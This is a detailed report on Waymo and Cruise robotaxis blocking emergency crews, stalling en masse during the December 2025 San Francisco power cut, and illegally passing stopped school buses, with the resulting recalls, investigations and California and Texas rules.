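Even if the update works fully, it would address only part of NHTSA's complaint, because it is meant to keep a car stopped at a junction once an officer has stopped it. The car on Interstate 280 needed to reverse, and the cars in Los Angeles and Atlanta needed to recognise that they should not enter a street at all. A Waymo that tried to overtake a police rolling roadblock on a California freeway in November 2026 needed to understand a signal from a moving patrol car.

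### Guidance for police and fire crews

The Police Executive Research Forum spoke to police officials in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco about their experiences with driverless cars, and called for standard procedures for police encounters with the cars. Without such procedures, an officer at a scene may have to work out under pressure how to stop or move a particular company's vehicle.

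Trefz, Ivie and colleagues (2025) developed two guides for the Texas Department of Transportation in *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, one on recognising automated vehicles and the other on interacting with them. They warned that their information was accurate only as of April 2025, because several companies had started or stopped operating in Texas during the 20-month project. Such guides can help an officer move a car that has already entered a scene, but keeping cars out still depends on the developer.

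## Cars that stop in the road and wait for remote help

Many of the cars that held up ambulances and fire crews were standing still, like the row of Waymos in Austin that moved only after someone contacted remote assistance. Developers design driverless cars to stop when their software cannot find a safe way forward. This approach fails when many cars need a remote worker's answer at once, as happened across San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

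### Why a confused car stops

A driverless car has no driver to take over, so its software needs a safe state it can reach alone. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A stopped car adds no speed to a collision, and stopping gives the software time to collect more sensor readings.

How safe the stop is depends on where the car ends up. A car at the kerb is out of the way, but it has to manoeuvre to get there, and a car in the middle of a junction has no kerb beside it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He wrote that a system arguably belongs at Level 3, where a human must be ready to take over, if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. He added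 that he did not know what Waymo's cars do while they wait for help.

Stopping in a lane can be the safest choice for the passengers and everyone the sensors can detect, but it can also delay an ambulance three blocks back that the sensors do not pick up. Drivers can usually steer round one stopped car, but several in the same junction can close it, and the cars may then block each other's way out.

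### How a remote assistance request works

Waymo's remote staff answer questions that its cars send rather than watching the cars continuously, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). The software can reject their advice, and it keeps working on the problem while it waits. It resolves most requests before a person responds, according to *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News of a letter from Waymo to Congress.

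At Waymo, only the Event Response Team, which is based in the United States and handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. That team can only prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, according to Particle News. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, the company told Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who questioned seven developers in February 2026.

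In answers published in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), several companies explained that their cars are often designed to go to a minimal risk condition if they cannot reach remote staff in time, typically by pulling off to the side of the road. Markey's staff pointed out that this plan depends on the car getting to the side without the guidance it is waiting for.

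Much of the report by Markey's staff concerns the delay on the connection. Waymo gave a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. May Mobility, another driverless vehicle developer, gave 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The staff cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but that finding applies to steering a moving car, which covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds at 30 miles an hour. Delay matters much less when a remote worker is telling a stationary car whether a lane is closed.

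The wait for a free agent can be far longer. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents, including its Event Response Team, on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in.

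Markey's staff also criticised Waymo for being the only company with agents overseas, who need a local driving licence but not an American one. It is reasonable to expect agents to know American road rules, but the agent whose wrong answer sent a Waymo past a loading school bus in January 2026 was working in Michigan. On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's remote operations. He conceded that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be a useful backup.

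### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of PG&E's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark over a large part of the city. Videos showed some Waymos stopping in front of dead signals with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of junctions while drivers swerved round them.

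More than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes during a power cut, according to SFCTA's account of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. That is about half the number of systems Waymo had recalled nationwide ten days before the outage. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car by hand, and police or fire crews removed at least two themselves. At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had started the power cut.

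Waymo's software already treated junctions with dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains why this was not enough. At some dark signals the software also asked a remote agent to confirm its choice, a precaution that dated from the company's early deployment. With a single failed light, this takes a few seconds of one agent's time. On 20 December the cars met thousands of dark lights, and the surge of requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion, which was bad enough in places that police officers had to direct traffic.

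The company also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If each of the 1,500 cars stalled at one signal, cars stalled at roughly one dark signal in six. This estimate is rough because some cars may have stalled several times, and others may have been stuck behind a stopped vehicle without asking for remote help themselves. Most of the cars moved again after a few minutes, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*.

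Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith had considered several others. The power cut might have taken down the mobile networks, leaving the cars unable to receive help, or the networks might have worked while the software rejected every suggestion the agents made. He also suspected that companies handle an overflow of requests badly, and that treating each car separately is a mistake when one robotaxi has to move before another can. Waymo's account supports the overflow explanation, but the others could still apply in a future emergency. Smith had not asked the company whether its cars can switch between networks, and a disaster that damages phone masts would show whether they can.

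At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. On the day of the power cut, it had suspended the service, told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

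Waymo representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, what the ratio of remote staff to cars was, or when the company would have more capacity. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had published figures of 70 agents and 3,000 cars, but these were company-wide averages for February and do not show how many agents were on duty during the power cut. The length of the obstruction matters most for judging the harm, because 1,500 cars stopped for two minutes each would be a much smaller failure than 1,500 stopped for half an hour.

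### An invented example of the queue

Remote staff who cope easily on a normal day can fall far behind when traffic signals go dark. Suppose that each of 1,500 cars drives for five minutes between dark signals, then stops and sends a request that takes an agent one minute to answer. Only the 1,500 cars and the 70 agents are real figures; the rest of the example is invented. Each car needs one minute of an agent's time in every six, so 70 agents can handle 420 cars, and with more cars than that, a queue forms.

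| Cars in the blackout area | Minutes each car stands at a signal | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | 1 | 70 |
| 840 | 7 | 490 |
| 1,500 | about 16 | about 1,150 |

Doubling the number of cars from 420 to 840 makes each stop seven times as long. With 1,500 cars, only about 350 are moving at any moment, because the agents release 70 cars a minute and each drives for five minutes before it stops again. The queue levels off only because waiting cars do not send new requests.

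Doubling the staff to 140 would cut the wait to just under six minutes, but about 800 cars would still be stopped. Reducing the number of requests works better. If each car needed help only once every half hour of driving, about 49 agents would be enough for all 1,500 cars. Waymo's software update takes this approach by letting the cars cross more dark junctions without asking for help.

Real conditions could be better than this, because the software settles some requests without an agent and a company can answer the most urgent first. They could also be worse, because agents have to deal with cars in other cities, and an agent's answer does not help a car boxed in by other stopped cars.

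### Reaching the company in an emergency

A police officer or firefighter who finds a stopped robotaxi can speak to the company through the car or call its emergency line. Waymo acknowledged at the hearing that the surge of requests from cars during the power cut also delayed answers on that line. Crews therefore had the most trouble reaching the company when its cars were most in the way. Responders waited up to 53 minutes, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese.

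The stalled cars also affected emergencies that didn't involve a robotaxi, because residents' 911 calls about the cars took up dispatchers' time. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, has told city leaders that a surge of such calls can delay help for people in life-and-death situations.

In spring 2026, officials from San Francisco and Austin complained to NHTSA in a private meeting, which WIRED reported and Jalopnik summarised. Carroll told the regulators that her city was seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon". The officials said that cars froze in emergencies and that connecting to the company took up to three minutes. Jalopnik's summary makes at least one error, placing the blocked ambulance from the Austin shooting in San Francisco, but Carroll's words are a direct quotation.

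Her claim is hard to test with the incident counts the two cities have published, and incidents would probably have increased anyway as the fleet grew. The improvement San Francisco's mayor reported in July covered a couple of years, so the cars could have improved over that period but gotten worse recently. However, the officials had direct experience of the cars, and the 53-minute wait was a failure whether or not the cars have gotten worse.

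Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders by December 2025. Jalopnik's writer, who has trained as a first responder, found that the company's training slides gave a decent overview of how the car works and how to disable it. They offered little help for an officer dealing with a car that does not respond, apart from a phone number to call. More training would not have shortened the 53-minute wait, because the delay was on the company's side of the call.

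At the hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that responders were removing too many disabled cars. California law did not require a developer to send anyone when its car crashed or blocked a street, as Conklin (2026) noted for the League of California Cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*.

### California's rules

When Cruise cars froze at junctions and blocked emergency crews in August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke the company's permit, according to the state Assembly's Transportation Committee. The DMV had no milder penalty to impose, so it negotiated a 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

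In April 2026 the California DMV adopted new rules, described in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company must now respond to a first responder's call within 30 seconds. The 53-minute wait would break this rule, but the rule covers only how quickly a company answers. In June 2023, a car blocked Engine 2 on Powell Street while the crew was already in contact with a Waymo employee.

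Local emergency officials can also issue an electronic geofencing directive, which marks out an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes from receiving the directive to order its fleet out, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Under California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the company's duty is to "issue direction" to the fleet, so a car stuck in traffic could leave later without the company missing its deadline, though some reports describe two minutes as the deadline for the cars to be gone. Two minutes is still much shorter than the half hour Waymo's restriction took on the night of the Austin shooting, according to a council member.

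A company that breaks a geofencing directive risks permit restrictions or a suspension. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance for ordinary traffic violations, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. These notices carry no set fine, as FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* noted. Companies must also keep a plan for how responders should deal with their cars and get them off the road, update it every year and support responders' training.

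A separate law, SB 1246, was enacted on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. Under it, a company whose car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes could be fined up to $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). A city attorney or county counsel must first bring a civil case, and the court then decides whether to impose a penalty, which goes to the city or county that sued, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026).

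Few of the documented obstructions would reach the threshold. The 40-minute delay to an ambulance during the power cut might, if a single car caused all of it. The Waymo that blocked Engine 2 for more than eight minutes would not, nor would the one that stopped across Nueces Street in Austin for about two. The fine therefore targets cars that a company has failed to retrieve, and does little about the short blockages that make up most of the documented cases.

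Other parts of the law bear more directly on what went wrong in December 2025:

- A company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at the same time.
- It must send a local technician immediately after a crash or at a responder's request. The DMV has until 1 July 2028 to set guidelines on how quickly the technician should arrive.
- If a failure across the fleet could create a traffic hazard or impede an emergency response, the company must immediately tell the local authorities where its cars are and what state they are in.
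- If a commercial driverless car has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral so that responders can push it, move it as they direct, or turn it off. This affects Zoox, whose carriage has no steering wheel.

An earlier version of the bill would have required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that such a ratio doesn't account for how often cars need help, and proposed measures such as requests per hour or per mile. The invented example supports the objection, because the ratio would require 500 workers for 1,500 cars, twice as many as needed when cars stop every five minutes and about ten times as many as needed when they stop every half hour. But regulators can use such measures only if companies disclose the figures, and all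 seven refused when Markey asked.

The digest of the final law has no fixed ratio. Under its wording, remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Waymo's agents in the Philippines give advice and do not drive, so they could continue under that wording.

From July 2028 companies will also have to send the DMV quarterly data on technicians' response times, immobilised cars, obstructions and responses to fleetwide failures, and the department will publish summary statistics. A $10,000 fine is small for a company that completes some 51,000 rides a day in California, and publication may put more pressure on it than the fine does. The statistics could also give San Francisco's supervisors some of the information they failed to get in March.

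### Texas's rules

Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required any company that carries passengers or goods commercially in driverless vehicles to hold an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, according to the department's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The law, SB 2807, also requires the company to give the state's Department of Public Safety a plan explaining how police, fire and ambulance crews should interact with its vehicles. Operating without the authorisation or the plan is a Class B misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The analysis lists no time limit for answering a responder's call or clearing a blocked street.

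The law requires each vehicle to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if a failure leaves its automated driving system unable to do the driving it was designed for. A car that waits at a dark signal for an agent's confirmation may not have failed in this sense, since its software is working as designed, so the requirement may not apply to the kind of stop that filled San Francisco's junctions with waiting cars.

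TxDMV can restrict or suspend an authorisation on safety grounds only if a vehicle's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It must first notify the company and allow a reasonable time to correct the problem. If it then acts, the company can ask for a review and later a hearing, and the authorisation is automatically reinstated if the hearing does not take place within 60 days of the department's final decision. However, the department can immediately suspend the authorisation of a company that fails to report material changes to its documents within 30 days.

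TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), an information sheet for police, explains that serious bodily injury includes injury that creates a substantial risk of death. A robotaxi that traps an ambulance carrying a critically ill patient could conceivably meet that test. The Waymo on Nueces Street probably would not, because the head of Austin's ambulance service did not believe it had affected any patient. If a car breaks a traffic law, police can still cite the company that holds the authorisation.

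## Passing stopped school buses

Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, the opposite of their error in the San Francisco power cut, when they stood still instead of moving. Many stopped for the bus as the law requires, then drove on while children were still getting on or off. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo in the first three months of the 2025–26 school year. Waymo found a fault in its software, updated its fleet and filed a recall, but its cars passed more buses that winter. None of the published cases involved a collision.

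### What the law requires

A school bus picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side. Some buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar at the front that makes children walk far enough ahead of the bus for its driver to see them. Other drivers must stop and stay stopped while the red lights are flashing or the stop arm is out.

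All 50 states and the District of Columbia apply their school bus stopping laws to traffic in both directions on a two-lane road without a median, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). State laws differ for four-lane roads and roads with medians. A driverless car therefore has to account for the state, the number of lanes and whether the road is divided to determine whether it must stop for a bus on the far side. Most of the public evidence comes from Texas, where, the NTSB notes, the law requires drivers both to stop and to remain stopped.

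The software has to recognise a school bus and its signals in time to stop. It then has to stay stopped while the signals require it, even when the lane ahead looks empty. Similarly, a car at a junction has to keep obeying an officer it can no longer see.

The law protects children the driver cannot yet see, such as a child walking round the front of the bus. Waymo said in its recall report that the cars' sensors could still detect pedestrians while passing buses. But quick detection did not prevent the Santa Monica collision. Waymo said its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her.

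Illegal passes that cause no collision don't trigger a federal crash report, so the number of known cases depends on who is filming. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district mails a $300 citation to the registered owner of any vehicle its cameras catch, so Waymo receives the citations for its cars, which are a tiny share of the thousands the district sends. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that the filmed cases are a small fraction of the total, because many places have no such cameras. Los Angeles' school district told Blad that it had no documented cases, which could mean that none happened or that nobody recorded them.

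### A rule that made cars leave too early

In the recall report it filed with NHTSA, numbered 25E084, Waymo traced the early departures to a conflict between the duty to stay and its older rule against impeding priority vehicles. That rule is sensible on an ordinary street, since a bus pulling out from a stop needs room. The trouble began with the new prediction method in a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo put on most of its fleet in mid-September. After that, an encounter could go wrong as follows:

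1. The car approaches a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and it slows or stops.
2. The software predicts what the bus and any other priority vehicle nearby will do next.
3. From this prediction, it wrongly calculates that the car is in the other vehicle's way.
4. The rule against impeding priority vehicles now requires the car to move, while the rule for school buses requires it to stay.
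5. The software ranks moving above staying, and the car drives past the bus.

The car could also have seemed to be impeding a vehicle other than the school bus. Waymo's report mentions "another priority vehicle", so a city bus waiting behind the car could presumably have had the same effect.

The wrong ranking could have been in the software for a long time without causing harm. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which suggests that the older predictions rarely, if ever, made a car stopped for a school bus appear to be in the way. Testing the new prediction method alone might have missed the problem, because the error appeared only when the software chose what to do.

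Waymo fixed the ranking with a hotfix, an urgent update outside its normal release schedule. The software should now keep the car still while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, even if it calculates that the car is blocking someone. This is more reliable than improving the predictions would have been, because it works even when a prediction is wrong. But the duty to stay still applies only if the software detects that the bus's signals are on. The same release included other changes to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

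### From Atlanta to the recall

The Atlanta incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation happened on 22 September 2025, shortly after the August release reached most of the fleet. According to NHTSA, the Waymo drove round the front of the bus, passing the crossing control arm close to students who were getting off, and then passed the stop arm on the other side. Waymo told the Austin television station KXAN that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* (2025) carried the station's report.

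This explanation differs from the one in the recall report, because if the software could not detect the signals, the car could have driven off without any conflict between rules. It also fits only the start of the manoeuvre. The car approached from the bus's right, where the stop arm would have been out of sight, but then drove along the bus's whole left side, where the arm was extended.

The chronology in Waymo's recall report starts on the same day, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The company later identified this as the first known event caused by the defect. It may be the Atlanta case, but the report doesn't include a city, and NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped at first.

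In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses and found the conflict between the rules. Austin's school district had meanwhile counted 12 passes, and on 29 October its lawyers asked Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines. The next day, a Waymo safety committee decided to release the hotfix. On 5 November, the company wrote to the district that it had made "certain software updates".

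The district took this to mean the problem was solved, but the rollout only began on 5 November and finished on 17 November. Waymos passed stopped buses five more times after the company's letter. In the last case, on 14 November, a Waymo on South First Street stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student was out of the road. Two days earlier, another Waymo had passed a bus in north Austin as students were crossing. Waymo told KXAN that in the incidents the district had identified, its cars proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path.

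Austin ISD wrote to Waymo again on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The district now counted 19 passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, and said that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The five latest passes supported the complaint that the updates were too slow, but they did not show that the new software had failed, because the cars may still have been running the old version.

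The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, and the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). In the email later published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to stop driving during those hours, but she did not order it to.

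There were reasonable arguments on both sides. The hours were known in advance, and a pause would have kept the cars away from almost every school bus while Waymo checked that the update worked. But no developer can guarantee perfect behaviour, and the pause would have covered more than eight hours of every school day. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo also believed its updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers. If they did, moving passengers to human-driven cars would not have made children safer, but the company's statement included no rate that the district could check.

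Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to file a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers pass buses. The company announced the decision that Friday and filed the report, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Any test of the remedy has to start from 17 November, not the filing date.

### Passes that the defect does not explain

Waymo linked the defect to 12 citations dated between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 passes by then, so at least seven had another cause or one that Waymo had not established.

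Some of the passes may have happened too early for the defect to have caused them. Austin's count starts on 19 August, the first day of school, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025). That is about a month before the first event that Waymo attributes to the defect. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes by late January 2026, counting from May 2025, before the August release.

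The videos also show more than one kind of error. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin's school district, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. That fits the recall, which covers cars that were "stopped or stopping" and then moved off. But he added that some cars did not stop before they reached the bus. In some of the videos KXAN reviewed, a Waymo drove past the first of a bus's two stop arms and halted abruptly beside the bus, before the second. A car that stops halfway along the bus seems to have recognised the signals too late, and changing the rank of a rule would not help it recognise them sooner.

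### The wrong answer of 12 January 2026

In the best-documented case after the update, a remote worker gave a Waymo the wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. According to the NTSB, its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two lanes each way and a turn lane, with no divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The Waymo, which had nobody on board, was travelling east in the left through-lane and was the first vehicle to stop.

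Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent its prompt to remote assistance, and another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the street. After the remote agent answered incorrectly, the Waymo drove past the bus and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus.

The recalled defect does not explain this pass. According to Waymo, all the affected cars had received the update eight weeks earlier. The defect made a car leave when the software calculated that it was blocking another vehicle, but this car waited until an agent answered its query. The new ranking keeps a car still only while the signals are on, and the agent's answer in effect meant that they were off.

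The problem began with the software, which could not determine by itself, in good light, whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?", also combined two questions, so a "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not explain why the agent answered incorrectly. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, or the four cars that had already driven past may have made it seem that traffic was allowed to pass.

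Waymo could also have made the software harder to overrule. When the software detects what may be a school bus loading, an unnecessary wait usually lasts little longer than the bus's stop, while a wrong "No" from a remote agent sends the car past children. The software could therefore keep the car stopped until its own cameras showed the lights off and the arms in, or until a second agent agreed with the first. There would still need to be a way to release the car, because a broken-down bus with its stop arm stuck out could otherwise hold it indefinitely. Waymo says its software can reject remote advice, but in this case the software followed it.

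The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates what the investigators have found. The NTSB has reported the agent's answer as a fact but has not yet determined the probable cause, which could include the design of the prompt or the software's difficulty with the signals.

NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in its request of 3 December 2025, to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the software or a remote worker decides that a car may proceed. It also asked for video of any remote assistance in each incident, and for documents on how Waymo changes the interface its remote workers use. According to Axios, Waymo's response was due on 20 January, eight days after the pass on East Oltorf Street.

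### Incidents after the update

At least seven passes in Austin happened after 17 November 2025. The details come from Blad, the NTSB, CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the aggregator Particle.news' summary *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

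| Date | What is known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | Waymo's 20th citation of the school year | CBS News |
| 11 and 12 December | One pass on each day, with stop arms out | Particle.news |
| 19 December | The car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to the bus | Blad |
| 12 January 2026 | The car stopped, then left after a remote agent's wrong answer | NTSB |
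| 14 January | The bus was on a special-needs route | NTSB |
| 25 March | Children were boarding the bus | Talk1370 |

Only the January 12 case has a published explanation. The public cannot tell which of the known problems caused the others, or whether the cause was new.

Sneed said the December 1 pass showed that the programming changes "did not resolve the issue", according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). The incident showed that Waymo's cars could still pass school buses illegally, but not whether the recalled defect remained, because a car that never recognised the signals would have broken the law in the same way.

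The passes did become less frequent. Austin recorded 19 in the roughly 12 weeks before the rollout finished and six in the eight weeks afterwards, up to 14 January. The weekly rate fell from about 1.5 to 0.7, but the true improvement was probably smaller because school holidays reduced the number of bus trips in the second period. The rate dropped more sharply later, with one more known case by the end of March. Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since its software update, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

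The district had also helped Waymo collect data. In early December it lent the company a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed. The session may still have been useful, since engineers need time to turn recordings into better software. According to School Bus Fleet, the tests were meant to help Waymo understand stop-arm lighting patterns and conditions. This focus suggests that the company suspected a problem with recognising the signals, which the new ranking could not fix.

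### The recall query

NHTSA opened its recall query on 6 November 2026, replacing the earlier evaluation, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). The recall concerned only the company's fifth-generation system, so most of the other cars presumably use the newer sixth. NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal. The query could lead it to demand a new or wider recall.

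NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it identified came after the update is hard to reconcile with the public record, which shows 19 passes in Austin before 17 November 2025 and seven after. NHTSA must either have unpublished reports of many later incidents or be leaving out many of the earlier ones. The totals are confidential, and the only public number in the agency's summary is eight citations from Austin. Those may be the citations issued after the update, but that is a guess.

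Even if most of the errors came after the update, the error rate may have fallen. The August release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, whereas almost a year passed between the end of the rollout and the recall query, and the fleet grew in that time. To compare the two periods, NHTSA would need to know how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each. It asked Waymo for that number in December 2025. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said only that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Even if the rate did fall, a single later pass caused by the old conflict between rules would show that the remedy has a gap.

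Waymo responded to the query by saying it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. By 5 November 2025, Austin's cameras had recorded 14 passes in the new school year. If the district was recording and fining drivers in the same way in autumn 2026, a fall from 14 to none in the same weeks would be a large improvement. But the statement covers only citations, so it leaves out any pass that no camera or officer recorded, and a citation for a recent pass may not have arrived yet.

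### What could have caused the later passes

Waymo changed the ranking of its rules for cases in which a car might be impeding another vehicle, but in some situations another rule may still outrank the duty to stay stopped. The clearest evidence of this would be a car that moved off without remote advice even though its software had correctly recognised the active signals.

**The software may have missed or misread the signals.** This explanation has the most support in the public evidence, though that evidence comes from a handful of cases. It includes the cars that did not stop before reaching the bus, the data collection on lighting patterns, the question sent from East Oltorf Street and Waymo's first explanation of the Atlanta case. If so, the remedy may have worked as designed while illegal passes continued for a reason the recall did not cover.

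Remote workers may have given other wrong answers. Only one case is confirmed, but nobody outside Waymo and the federal agencies knows how many of the other passes followed a request for help.

The software may have applied the wrong law. On a road with several lanes, it has to decide whether traffic on the far side must also stop. NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach varied by location and whether the company believed that approach complied with each applicable law. NHTSA also counts passing a bus that is only beginning to extend its stop arm as an incident, so its total may include some passes that local police would not treat as an offence.

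**A later release may have caused a new error.** The August 2025 release made an old rule hazardous by changing a different part of the software, and any later update could do something similar. So the remedy could have worked in November and failed after another change.

Several of these explanations may be true at once. NHTSA has asked for the information that would show which ones are correct, including the software version in each car, the time of any request for remote help, and reconstructions of what the software predicted and planned. The public will find out only if the agency publishes its analysis or Waymo files another recall.

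The NTSB is investigating all the Austin passes, not just the recalled defect. It opened the inquiry on 23 January 2026 and later added the 25 March pass. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between January 2027 and January 2028.

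## City buses and trams

A city bus has no stop arm, and other drivers may usually pass it while passengers get on and off. Driverless cars can still hit a city bus or tram after misjudging how it will move, or delay one by stalling in its lane or driving onto its tracks. Federal crash reports leave out delays, so the evidence for those comes mostly from San Francisco's transport agency, passengers' videos and local news.

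### The Cruise car that hit an articulated bus

On 23 March 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 miles an hour. The bus had pulled out from a stop into the car's lane and then halted. Nobody was hurt. Cruise called the damage to its car minor, while Claims Journal (2023) called it moderate. In Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the company's chief executive described the bus's behaviour as reasonable and predictable, so by the developer's own account the car was at fault.

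The bus was articulated, with a flexible joint between its two sections. Software can track most vehicles as one rigid box with a position, a heading and a speed. One box doesn't fit an articulated bus well in a turn, because the two sections point in different directions, so the software can track them as two linked boxes. The rear section has to follow the front, so the front's path is a good guide to where the rear will go, and Cruise's software relied on this link.

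Software also has to keep track of things that pass out of view. A pedestrian who walks behind a parked van is still there, and a car that forgot about her would be dangerous. Each practice is sensible, but together they caused the crash. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), it happened as follows:

1. The bus pulled out of its stop ahead of the car, and the software detected both sections.
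2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section completely hid the front.
3. The software went on predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward with the traffic, and that the rear section would follow it.
4. The bus slowed down within a few seconds of the front disappearing from view.
5. The software acted on its prediction instead of the rear section's actual movement, and the car braked too late.

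The software had detected the bus and modelled it as able to bend, so the error was in predicting its motion. Because the two sections are joined, the front must be slowing if the rear is. The software apparently used the front to predict the rear, but did not use the rear to correct its estimate of the front.

The car may have needed only slightly more warning. If the bus had already stopped and the car was braking firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, the car needed about 2.5 more metres to stop. At 20 miles an hour, a car covers that distance in less than 0.3 seconds. This is a rough estimate because Cruise did not publish the car's earlier speed or how hard it braked.

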